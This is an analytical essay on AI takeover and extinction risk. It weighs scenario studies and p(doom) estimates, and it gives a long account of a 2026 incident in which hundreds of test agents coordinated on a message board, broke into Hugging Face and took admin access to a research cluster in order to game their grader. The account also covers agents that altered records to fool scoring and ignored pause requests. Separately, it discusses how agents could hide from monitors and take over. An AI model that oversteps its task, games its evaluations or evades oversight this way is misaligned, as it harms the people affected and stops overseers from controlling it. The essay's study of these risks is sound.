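The survivors' prospects also depend on what caused the deaths. After a pandemic, farmland would be unharmed and a small population could live for some time on food stored for a much larger one. After a nuclear war, the survivors might face years of failed harvests. If someone heated the planet until nowhere was habitable, everyone would die, no matter how many people were alive at the start.

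Survivors might also live on without ever recovering. RAND's report warns that a collapsed society would be less able to withstand natural disasters, so the species might still die out even if enough people survived to repopulate. Sienicki and Sienicki treat irreversible collapse as a separate outcome, in which survivors have permanently lost the capacity to build a viable civilisation. Their standard for recovery doesn't require rebuilding today's institutions or technology. Even so, it is hard to say in advance which disasters would cause permanent collapse, since nothing comparable has ever happened to the whole world at once.

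Estimates of a minimum viable population also assume that nobody is trying to prevent recovery. A few thousand people in a remote valley might be enough to restart humanity after a pandemic, but not if machines were still searching for them or taking over their land. The survivors' prospects would then depend less on their number than on whether the AI was still running. They would have centuries to recover if it had stopped working along with the power stations, but otherwise they might survive only until it found them.

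### What the three routes leave out

The Existential Risk Observatory's main criticism is that conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. After German aircraft bombed Rotterdam in 1940 and killed about 1,150 people, the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. On this count, Germany gained control by killing only about 0.01% of the population. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that an AI could take over in a similar way, perhaps using propaganda and hired workers, and then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

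The figure understates the force and loss of life that conquest requires. The Dutch had already lost thousands of soldiers and civilians in several days of fighting, and a powerful army was inside the country. But the occupation that followed supports the rest of the argument, because control made killing on a much larger scale possible. The occupiers murdered about 100,000 Dutch Jews, roughly three-quarters of the community, and the country's population registers made the victims easier to find. Even so, about a quarter of the intended victims survived in a small, flat and densely policed country, which suggests that control does not automatically lead to complete extermination.

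One reader objected that the reply changes the question, because RAND had asked about methods of killing everyone rather than about conquest. The objection is fair if we consider only the question RAND chose. But RAND's analysis is strongest for an AI that still has enemies, needs human workers and must act before people stop it. Once an AI has taken control, it no longer needs to hide, and most of the obstacles in the study become much smaller. The study therefore can't support the general claim that it would be very hard for *any* AI to kill everyone. The difficulty comes earlier, when the AI has to gain control and learn to do without people.

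An AI in permanent control would have no need to hurry, so it could also use methods that take a century or more. A population that shrank by 2% a year would fall from 8.2 billion to 8,200 in a little under 700 years. If no more children were born, humanity would die out in roughly 120 years without anyone being killed. However, the previous section's arguments suggest that such an AI might have little reason to eliminate humanity.

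A robot workforce would remove another obstacle that RAND identifies. The report assumes that an AI would need human helpers or generally capable robots to act in the physical world, and that human maintainers would disappear as a pandemic spread. Both points hold for present systems, but neither would stop an AI with a self-sufficient economy. The Observatory thinks the report overstates the need for robots, because an AI could pay people to do the work. Paying people might get an attack started, but it would be less useful for hunting survivors after a collapse, when money would be worthless and the hired workers would be dying with everyone else.

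The authors examined each route mostly by itself, though they acknowledge that a capable attacker might "employ multiple methods together", so that no single one would have to kill almost everyone. Combining methods makes extinction more likely than any one method would, but by less than multiplying their survival rates implies. If one attack left 8.2 million people alive and another killed 99.9% of those, 8,200 would remain, but this assumes that people survive the two attacks for unrelated reasons. People who survived the first because they lived on a remote island would probably be hard to reach the second time as well, and they would know that they were in danger.

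The study also concludes that extinction by any of the three routes it examined would not be plausible unless someone were seeking it. That conclusion doesn't cover deaths that are a side effect of something else, such as the loss of farmland to a machine economy or the waste heat from its growth. RAND's heating scenario shows that making the planet uninhabitable is possible in principle. The scenario is so difficult because it requires secrecy, which machines that already ran the world would not need.

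### The attacks in the popular scenarios

In *AI 2027*, the AI attacks with biological weapons first and drones afterwards, which fits the structure that RAND's analysis calls for. By then the AI has the physical control, human trust and independence from human workers that RAND lists. The scenario also covers people who escape the disease, whom most shorter accounts leave out. However, it doesn't estimate how many would escape, explain how the drones would find them, or indicate how long this would take.

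In Clymer's story, the AI U3 attacks earlier, while it still needs people, and about 240 million survive. This fits RAND's reasoning better than a story in which an equally dependent AI kills everyone. The stories by Critch and Tsimerman also stop short of describing extinction. The pathogen that a robotics company releases kills "most humans", but presumably few of the company's vaccinated employees. The drone war kills "almost all humans", and the abandonment of farming kills most of those who remain. Their word "omnicide" allows for some survivors.

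Toby Walsh doubts that a virus could kill everyone. He writes in Information Age that, as a rule of biology, viruses that spread easily are typically less fatal. A virus that kills people quickly has less time to spread, so natural selection often favours milder forms.

This pattern is only a tendency, though, and a very deadly virus can sometimes spread widely. In 1950 Australia released a virus to control its rabbits. At first it killed more than 99% of the animals it infected, yet it spread across much of the continent. By common estimates the rabbit population fell by only about five-sixths, because many rabbits never caught the disease. Milder strains then became common, the rabbits grew more resistant, and their numbers recovered.

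Walsh's rule is weaker still against a deliberate attack. Natural selection favors viruses that spread, but a designer could be trying to kill, and an engineered threat need not follow the patterns that evolution produces. Walsh reports that Stanford researchers had recently used an AI model to create 16 new viruses. This means future threats won't be limited to those that arise naturally, though it is no evidence that anyone can create a virus that could kill nearly everyone. Walsh's better point is that killing *everyone* with a virus is remarkably hard, because some people would never be infected, even if his rule about lethality failed completely.

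The extinction in *AI 2027* therefore depends far more on the robots than on the biological weapon. A pathogen could kill most people within months, but only an AI with working factories, fuel, sensors and machines on every continent could spend the following years searching for survivors.

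## Would people notice and stop it in time?

Even by the fastest estimates, a machine economy would take years to build, and people could interrupt the work at almost any point. An account of economic takeover therefore has to explain why they wouldn't interrupt it.

Sceptics think people would notice and stop a takeover in time, because they expect AI systems to fail visibly and on a small scale first, and companies, courts and governments to correct each failure. Fast-takeover authors expect the most dangerous system to behave well until resistance is useless, so the failures people see will come from systems too weak to hide them. Slow-displacement authors expect people to see the change happening, and many to dislike it, but they don't expect people to agree on a response because whoever holds back first loses out.

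People can notice a danger and still fail to act on it. In *AI 2027*, the committee keeps using Agent-4 even after the evidence against it has leaked. Real events in the summer of 2026 tested both whether people would notice a danger and whether they would act on it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a piece of software and bring back a hidden string of characters as proof. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards for the test to measure what the models could do.

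Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the fullest outside account in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which METR and Redwood Research published after the three spent six days at OpenAI. The company had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. On July 8, an agent stuck on its task left a request for help in a shared internal system. Other agents found the request and began using the system as a message board. About 1,200 agents used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

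The agents divided up the work. One calling itself PHASEONE[big] handed out hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often passed parts of them on. Investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point worked on something that traced back to PHASEONE[big]. Other agents recruited those with little budget left and pressed them to run experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own chances but would teach the group something. The coordination was far from perfect, and agents sometimes blocked one another's work or ignored requests to pause.

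The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test was graded, so that they could fool the grader. They had worked out how to produce the answers within hours, but they had read the published paper about ExploitGym and believed that a grader would also check how they had found each answer. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so the attack could not have raised their scores. Early reports, such as Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, said instead that the agents wanted to steal the answers.

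Many of the tasks may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI's agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible, and some tried increasingly risky ways to get a pass.

The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task and wrong. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon took part. One reasoned that it should not harm a real company, then read the word "GO" from another agent and treated it as permission. A few refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical".

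### How it came to light

OpenAI had several chances to notice before the attack, as its blog post and OpenAI's longer technical report both acknowledge.

| Date | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using an earlier message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | The leaders who handle the July incidents do not learn how serious this is |
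| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert, and staff trace it to agents in a hacking test | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| July 4–5 | The agents' activity crashes the shared system | OpenAI tightens access and resumes its hacking tests on July 7 |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack | OpenAI does not yet know that its own agents are responsible |
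| July 19–21 | An alert leads OpenAI to the agents, which have gained administrator access to one of its research clusters | OpenAI begins stopping the tests, makes the connection on July 20 and announces it the next day |

OpenAI did not understand what had happened until about eight weeks after the first sighting. The victim disclosed the attack before the attackers' developer knew about it.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This claim has the benefit of hindsight, but it is believable because the agents wrote out much of their reasoning in fairly readable English. Better monitoring would not have fixed the failure on June 27, when a tool alerted staff and they correctly identified the cause, but the test continued. OpenAI has since told staff to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert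 is false.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models got into real companies' systems during tests that a contractor had wrongly connected to the internet. A search of about 141,000 records found three of them. The fourth happened in January, but Anthropic staff found it only in August, while gathering records for METR. Anthropic then scanned 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate case from its own testing, in which Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer into approving malicious code.

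So far, then, serious failures have come to light, as sceptics expect, though often late and sometimes because someone outside the company noticed.

The limits of the OpenAI inquiry make it hard to say how unusual the July attack was. Wijk and colleagues could study only the days around the attack and answer only seven agreed questions. They had no access to the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove confidential material from their report. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. Commenters on the report's LessWrong edition, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, objected to calling the inquiry independent, and one wanted investigators to have the same powers as those who examine plane crashes. These criticisms are serious but matter less for the basic facts, since OpenAI's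 own account is at least as damaging.

### What the agents wanted and what they controlled

The break-in is good evidence for the second step in the takeover scenarios, a conflict between AI's aims and people's, because hundreds of agents did something their developers did not want and often knew it. But the agents' aim was narrow. Redwood Research described them as pursuing scores rather than a longer-term scheme, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026).

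There is less evidence for the third step, gaining control of the economy or of force. The agents controlled some computers at two companies for days and lost them once people reacted. People had a clear way to regain control, so this was not a loss of control in the stricter sense. The case also provides no evidence about killing, and the inquiry did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

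Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, draws a more alarming conclusion in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026). She writes that, compared with the cheating seen six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. She was most struck by the scale of the cooperation and the agents' willingness to sacrifice their own results for others. She expects that within about six months, agents will be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. Such a group could recruit newer models and gradually take over the company's research as staff handed over more work. By then, governments and armies might depend on the same systems.

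Cotra's percentage compares how agents behave. It is not a probability, and it doesn't measure physical power. One reader listed possible routes to takeover, from a robot coup to biological weapons, and thought most would not be available within six months. Another replied that Cotra had dated only the first stage, which seems the right reading. The later stages depend on people continuing to hand over work without checking it, and on agents that want something more lasting than a good score.

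Cotra also says this may be the last clear warning. The agents made little effort to hide from people. Around 7% of the records that investigators examined contained small alterations by the agents, but in the cases they saw, the agents were trying to fool the scoring program. Cotra thinks they could easily have tried to fool human investigators instead. This is the strongest support the incident gives the fast-takeover view, because it explains how people could catch one failure and miss a later one. But people would now be looking for such deception, and nobody knows whether agents would get better at it faster than people would get better at detecting it.

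### Official and independent verdicts

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February, found that current AI systems lack the capabilities to cause a lasting loss of control but are improving in relevant areas, such as working without supervision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) agreed in August, while noting growing evidence of behaviour that undermines control. It cites the Safety Report for this judgment, so it is not an independent finding.

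METR's October review covered only one company, Anthropic, which had judged that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They placed much less weight on safeguards or alignment training, and they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but did not ask for any cuts.

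The headings of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) show the same imbalance. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have a severe and pervasive misalignment it has failed to detect, but only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent catastrophe if such a misalignment existed.

If a model is rated low-risk only because it can't do much damage, each new model needs a new assessment, and the rating no longer holds once models become capable of serious damage. A rating would last longer if it were based on safeguards that had stopped a capable system from doing harm.

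The evidence behind the ratings is also thin. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed the available tests and found only weak support for the claim that current models could cause a loss of control, but attributed this to immature tests rather than low risk. Models increasingly suspect that they are being tested, and Anthropic and the AI Security Institute disagree about whether newer Claude models have behaved better because of this suspicion or because of better training.

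### The response to the warning

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", meaning a harmful event, well short of a catastrophe, that gives people reason to act before one happens. Whether people do act on warning shots is a central question in the debate. If they do, a series of small failures should make a large one less likely.

The companies did respond, in ways that slowed their own work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for its next public models, and a longer hold on its largest planned run. The company now monitors far more of its agents' work, and the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Nolan reports that Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind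 and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help create a way to slow development if necessary. Anthropic's chief executive signed it, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it within hours.

Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model fell short in alignment tests. Also that autumn, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to its own employees', and OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors. In November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. At the end of that month OpenAI's leaders proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported.

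These measures count against the simplest story, in which society is in denial and nobody reacts. But most are voluntary, and development has continued. About seven weeks after the report of the shelved model, OpenAI released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. METR's estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic covers a period that included the pause. The outside assessors can publish their conclusions, but the companies can remove confidential details. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing", rather than one-off decisions.

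Legislators have moved more slowly. According to *OpenAI tightens controls*, an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website, members of Congress in July introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to keep the ability to shut down, slow or suspend their models. Such a law would help in a case like July's. But OpenAI was already able to stop the June test, and its staff advised against doing so.

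Disclosure has been uneven too. Fortune reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June. According to Information Age, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the Australian government did not hear of it until September.

The response also deals almost entirely with agents that break rules, while the slow-displacement view is about agents that follow them. Replacing workers may never produce a single event that shocks people into acting. Part of the response even fits that view, since OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models, and the July investigators could not have read their records in time without AI. People may have good reasons for handing over this work, but they then depend on AI to check whether AI is under control.

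### Competition between companies and states

In the scenarios, competition explains why people who see the danger keep going. OpenBrain fears DeepCent, and the companies in Critch's stories fear rivals that automate faster. But competition does not always prevent a pause. In 2026, two leading rivals both stopped some training while preparing to sell shares to the public. The pauses were short, though, and Nolan notes that the companies were also trying not to fall so far behind that customers would leave.

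How hard it is to stop depends on what each company would do if it could trust the others. Suppose two companies rate the possible results as follows, where a higher number is better for the company making the choice:

| Choice | Rival slows | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 4 | 1 |
| Continue | 3 | 2 |

If p is the chance that the rival slows, slowing is the better choice when

4p + 1(1 − p) > 3p + 2(1 − p)

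which means that p must be above 1/2. Each company would like to slow down but is afraid of being the only one. A reliable way to check on the rival could be enough to change its decision. If winning the race alone were worth 5 instead of 3, the companies would be in a prisoner's dilemma, and checking would not be enough without penalties.

The open letter suggests that many people at the leading companies see their situation as the first kind. But signing a letter is easy, and a company that secretly preferred to race would also have reason to sign. It would be more convincing if companies accepted inspections that could make them lose a lead.

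Competition also makes problems harder to notice. Anthropic redacted parts of the METR report on its research speed for competitive reasons, and OpenAI limited how much of the agents' reasoning Wijk and colleagues could quote for similar reasons. These are ordinary business precautions, but they leave governments and the public with less information about the danger they are supposed to judge.

States are harder to stop than companies, because a government can order its own companies to stop but not a rival country's. OpenAI expects many other models, including freely available ones, to match its agents' hacking abilities soon, so a pause by a few American companies would delay the danger without removing it. An agreement between the United States and China would cover more of the leading developers, though each side would need to verify what the other was doing in its data centres. The scenarios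 are right that this is difficult, but they are less convincing when they treat failure as the natural outcome. A government that believed AI might overthrow it would have a selfish reason to stop, even if its rival continued.

### What to watch for

A fall in reported incidents would be hard to interpret, because agents might be behaving better or hiding their misbehaviour better, or companies might be reporting less. METR wants companies to log all such incidents and let independent researchers examine the most serious, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. That would help with under-reporting. Companies could also plant examples of misbehaviour and see how many their monitors catch, to find out whether agents are hiding it.

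The sceptical view would gain support if monitors caught planted and real misbehaviour within hours, and if serious incidents became rarer even as agents grew more capable and did more work. If a company gave up a valuable lead because of a failed safety test and stayed behind for a year, that would be strong evidence that companies can correct problems despite competition.

The strongest evidence for the fast-takeover view would be the discovery that AI agents had deliberately hidden from people for months, especially if they were pursuing something that outlasted their assigned tasks. Slow displacement would look more likely if governments and companies agreed that they were becoming too dependent on AI, announced limits, and then relaxed them whenever a rival pulled ahead.

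Cotra's forecast can be checked soonest, since her six months end in February 2027. If a company found and removed a hidden group of agents by then, she would have been right about what agents can do, but people would still have been able to stop them.

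## How the probability estimates are built

Most p(doom) figures are given without an explanation of how they were reached. The best-known exception is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (April 2021), which Joseph Carlsmith wrote while working at the funder Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith split the danger into six premises about the years up to 2070, gave each a probability and multiplied them.

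### Six premises and a product

The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. The systems must also make plans and understand how gaining power would affect those plans. Each premise's probability assumes that all earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
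| 2. People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems seek power in ways nobody intended and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

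Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the individual premises. The first two premises look much more likely to be true now than in 2021, since companies already run agents that plan for themselves and can break into other companies' systems. Setting both probabilities to 100% raises the product of all six to 9.9%.

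Most of the remaining doubt is about the third and fifth premises. Carlsmith expected ordinary testing to reveal many unsafe systems before anyone used them. He also considered a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six Hurricane Katrinas, to be far short of the end of human control.

### From disempowerment to death

Carlsmith's 5% estimate is for an existential catastrophe caused by human disempowerment, which does not require anyone to die. He counts anything that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity as an existential catastrophe, so the estimate includes scenarios in which people live comfortably but have no power over decisions.

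An estimate of deaths needs a further number, *d*, the chance that such a takeover kills most people. It can leave out the sixth premise, which is about how bad the loss of power would be:

P(most people die) = 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × d

Nobody knows *d*. For illustration, 50% is close to Christiano's and Greenblatt's guesses about deaths after a takeover, and it gives 2.7%. The result moves a good deal when one number changes:

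| Change | Chance that most people die |
|---|---|
| None | 2.7% |
| Premise 1 rises from 65% to 95% | 4.0% |
| Premise 3 rises from 40% to 80% | 5.4% |
| Premise 3 falls from 40% to 10% | 0.7% |
| Premise 5 falls from 40% to 5% | 0.3% |
| *d* rises from 50% to 90% | 4.9% |
| *d* falls from 50% to 10% | 0.5% |

Raising any one of these probabilities to 100% would multiply the result by at most 2.5, so someone who thinks the estimate is far too low has to raise several of them. A sceptic needs to be right about only one step, because a single probability close to zero brings the whole result close to zero.

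Carlsmith tested his own figures in a similar way. Low and high values for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and he admitted that his central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, partly with his mood. A three-premise version also gave about 5%, but this is a weak check because he already knew the result of his six-premise version.

Twelve reviewers gave their own estimates. The lowest, from the philosopher David Thorstad, was 0.00002%, and the highest, from Nate Soares of MIRI, was above 77%. The median was about 3%. Splitting the argument into premises helped show where the reviewers disagreed, though it did not bring their estimates together. For example, Daniel Kokotajlo gave the first premise 77%, fairly close to Carlsmith's figure, but gave the fifth 95%, compared with Carlsmith's 40%.

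### Why a chain of steps can understate the risk

Multiplication is correct only if each probability really does assume the earlier steps. This is hard to do, because the steps often share a cause. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI is hard to control. If it is, each of three steps to catastrophe has a 90% chance of happening, and if it isn't, each has a 10% chance. Taken alone, every step has a 50% chance, and multiplying those gives 12.5%. The true figure is

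0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ ≈ 36.5%

or almost three times as much. Once the first step has happened, AI is probably hard to control, so the later steps become much more likely. Someone who forgets to make that adjustment will underestimate the risk.

People also hesitate to give very high probabilities, so a longer list of steps tends to produce a lower total. Ten steps at 90% each multiply to 35%. Yudkowsky calls this mistake the "multiple-stage fallacy". Kokotajlo raised the same worry in his review, where his overall estimate was 65% although his six probabilities multiply to 44%.

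A chain of premises also leaves out other routes to the same result. Carlsmith acknowledged that multiplying his six probabilities gave a lower bound, and he suggested adding a percentage point or two for power-seeking that did not fit all six premises. He excluded catastrophes in which AI gives the wrong people power, so his figure does not cover all the danger from AI.

Eli Lifland, who later worked on *AI 2027*, argues in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that Carlsmith should ask how humanity reaches a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely, rather than how it avoids catastrophe. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, praises the report as clear and well reasoned but thinks that survival, rather than catastrophe, requires many things to go right.

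An estimate can change greatly depending on whether a forecaster lists the steps required for catastrophe or the steps required for safety. If catastrophe requires five steps, each with an 80% chance, its probability is 33%. If safety requires five steps, each with an 80% chance, the probability of catastrophe is 67%. A forecaster could easily find both lists reasonable. Writing out both and checking whether the probabilities of catastrophe and safety add up to 100% would reveal the inconsistency.

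### Why a detailed story can overstate it

A specific story can also seem more likely than it should. In autumn 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. One group gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. Another group gave a median of 10% when the question specified that the cause would be people's inability to control AI. The second estimate should not be higher, because one cause can't be more likely than all causes together. The groups contained different people, which may explain some of the gap, but naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

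Carlsmith had a related doubt about his own argument, which felt to him like "a very specific way things could go". He generally expected such visions to be wrong, often in ways that nobody discussing them had thought of. He also noted that most people he talked to about the subject were friends and colleagues who were already worried.

Thorstad disputes the third premise most directly, giving it a probability of 0.1%. This fits his objection that agents don't always seek power just because it would be useful to them. In his 2026 paper, he concludes that none of the leading defences of instrumental convergence is strong enough to support the argument from power-seeking.

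One reply is that Carlsmith needs only some of the systems in use to seek power, not most possible agents. Another is that the lack of a good argument for a premise is no reason to put its probability at 0.1%. The July break-in also makes that figure hard to defend, since hundreds of agents took control of computers that nobody had given them. Christian Tarsney, who defends a limited form of instrumental convergence, gave the third premise 50% and still reached a total of only 3.5%.

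Thorstad's total would stay very low even if he accepted these replies. Replacing his 0.1% with Carlsmith's 40% would raise his total to only about 0.009%, because he also gives the second premise 20% and the fifth 0.5%. He is most doubtful that misbehaving AI could permanently disempower humanity, and the incidents of 2026 provide little evidence on that point.

### Two estimates that agree by accident

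Two step-by-step estimates on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, give almost the same figure. One gives a 2.76% chance that AI dooms humanity by 2040. The other, in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone, but sets no date.

The review simply multiplies the chances that five safeguards fail:

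| Safeguard | Chance it saves us | Chance it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Present training methods turn out to be enough | 70% | 30% |
| Better alignment methods work | 70% | 30% |
| A near miss leads people to shut AI down | 60% | 40% |
| AI can't kill or disempower everyone | 20% | 80% |

Most of the optimism comes from the two alignment steps. If each had a 40% chance of success instead of 70%, the total would be 10.4%. The two steps may well fail together, because whatever made present methods fail could also make better ones fail. The reviewer says that each figure already allows for the failure of the others, but 70% is surprisingly high for better methods after present ones have failed.

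The 2.76% estimate starts with a flowchart of claims about AI, which gives a probability of 31%. The writer then multiplies this by 0.75 because past predictions of doom failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting world events) see little risk, and by 0.6 because AI developers and governments don't behave as though they expect to die. Together, these three adjustments reduce the 31% to less than a tenth of its value, so they affect the estimate far more than the flowchart does.

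The writer also multiplies the probability by 0.75, 0.2 and 0.6 but calls these numbers Bayes factors, which should multiply the odds. A probability of 30.63% means odds of 0.44, and 0.44 × 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.6 is about 0.04, which corresponds to a probability of 3.8% rather than 2.76%. A more serious problem is that the 0.2 relies on a study that had recruited sceptics.

The two totals do little to support each other, because one writer was fairly worried by the argument and then deferred to other people, while the other found the argument itself unconvincing.

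### Forecasts by groups

The study with the sceptics followed a larger tournament, which 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* discusses. The Forecasting Research Institute held it in 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. AI experts gave a median 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and superforecasters gave 0.38%. Extinction meant fewer than 5,000 survivors. Months of debate barely changed either group's estimates.

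In spring 2023 the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports median estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100: 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% in the sceptical group. The definition covered extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years. The medians rose to 32% and 1% when the question was whether more than 60% of people would die within a five-year period before 2100. The sceptics thus considered mass death about eight times as likely as an existential catastrophe.

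These results are now mainly of historical interest. More recent forecasts ask about somewhat different outcomes:

| Group and date | Outcome | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 leaders and thinkers on existential risk, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | – | 25% |
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2% | 5% |
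| The same panel, if AI progress is slow | Same | 1% | 2% |
| The same panel, if AI progress is rapid | Same | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models, September 2026 | AI causes the death of at least 10% of humanity | 6% | 12.3% |

The 25% comes from a gathering of people who already worked on such risks, so it is weak evidence of what other experts believe. It also combines very different outcomes. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment.

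The panel's conditional figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). There, "rapid progress" means that AI can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work by 2030. The panel answered before the July break-in and before METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had doubled, so it might give higher figures now. The late dates its members expect for advanced AI also help explain the low figures. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expects artificial general intelligence only by 2050, decades later than the AI Futures Project does.

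It would help to know how likely the panel considers rapid progress. Its earlier answers are hard to use because panellists predicted what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, and, as a commenter on *Introducing LEAP* pointed out, an expected share of votes isn't a probability.

The AI models' figures are medians from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). For 2050, the four models ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI now equals or beats the best human forecasters on traditional questions, but that researchers still need to learn how far this skill extends to less traditional ones. Forecasting a catastrophe on this scale is very different from answering a traditional question.

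Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters had underestimated the previous 18 months of AI progress more than experts had. This is a good reason to give less weight to their views on how fast AI will improve, but a weaker reason to discount their views on whether AI would kill people.

A group's estimate also depends on how bad an outcome has to be to count. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026), 272 experts judged each of 24 AI risks more than 5% likely to cause catastrophic outcomes. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported the headline finding as a one-in-five chance, within five years, of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm that could kill millions. The institute's panel gave only 0.3% by 2030, but its question required more than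 800 million deaths, so both estimates could be right.

### Personal figures

The best-known individual estimates differ even more in what they measure:

| Person | Figure | Outcome | Horizon | Condition | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years | None | Post on X, September 2026 |
| Buck Shlegeris | "Maybe" 20% | Death, enslavement, or wars and other damage that end normal life | One year | None in the quoted sentence | Post on X, November 2026 |
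| Paul Christiano | A "coin flip" | AI takeover | None given | Developers build AI as fast as they can | Lecture, November 2026 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | AI wipes out humanity | 20 years, for an early 10% estimate | None | Several interviews, from before 2026 |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25%, later 25% | Something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation, including through misuse | None given | None | Podcast, October 2023; Axios event, September 2025 |
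| Elon Musk | 10–20%, later 20% | AI ends humanity | None given | None | Conference, March 2024 |

Only Hubinger's figure and Hinton's early 10% combine literal extinction with a clear deadline. Christiano's figure applies to a course that people could still avoid, and most of the numbers for Amodei and Musk that circulated in 2026 were at least a year old. AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving gives one of the highest recent estimates in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), putting the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%.

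The figures also change as people repeat them. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes Hubinger's post correctly but then describes its ten-year horizon as "by 2030". The Forecasting Research Institute calls Amodei's 25% a chance of human extinction, but Axios describes it as the chance of a catastrophic outcome. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"* (Wilkins, 2026) attributes Shlegeris's sentence to Christiano, probably by mistake, since Wennerberg had quoted it as part of a post by Shlegeris five days earlier and linked to a reporter's reply.

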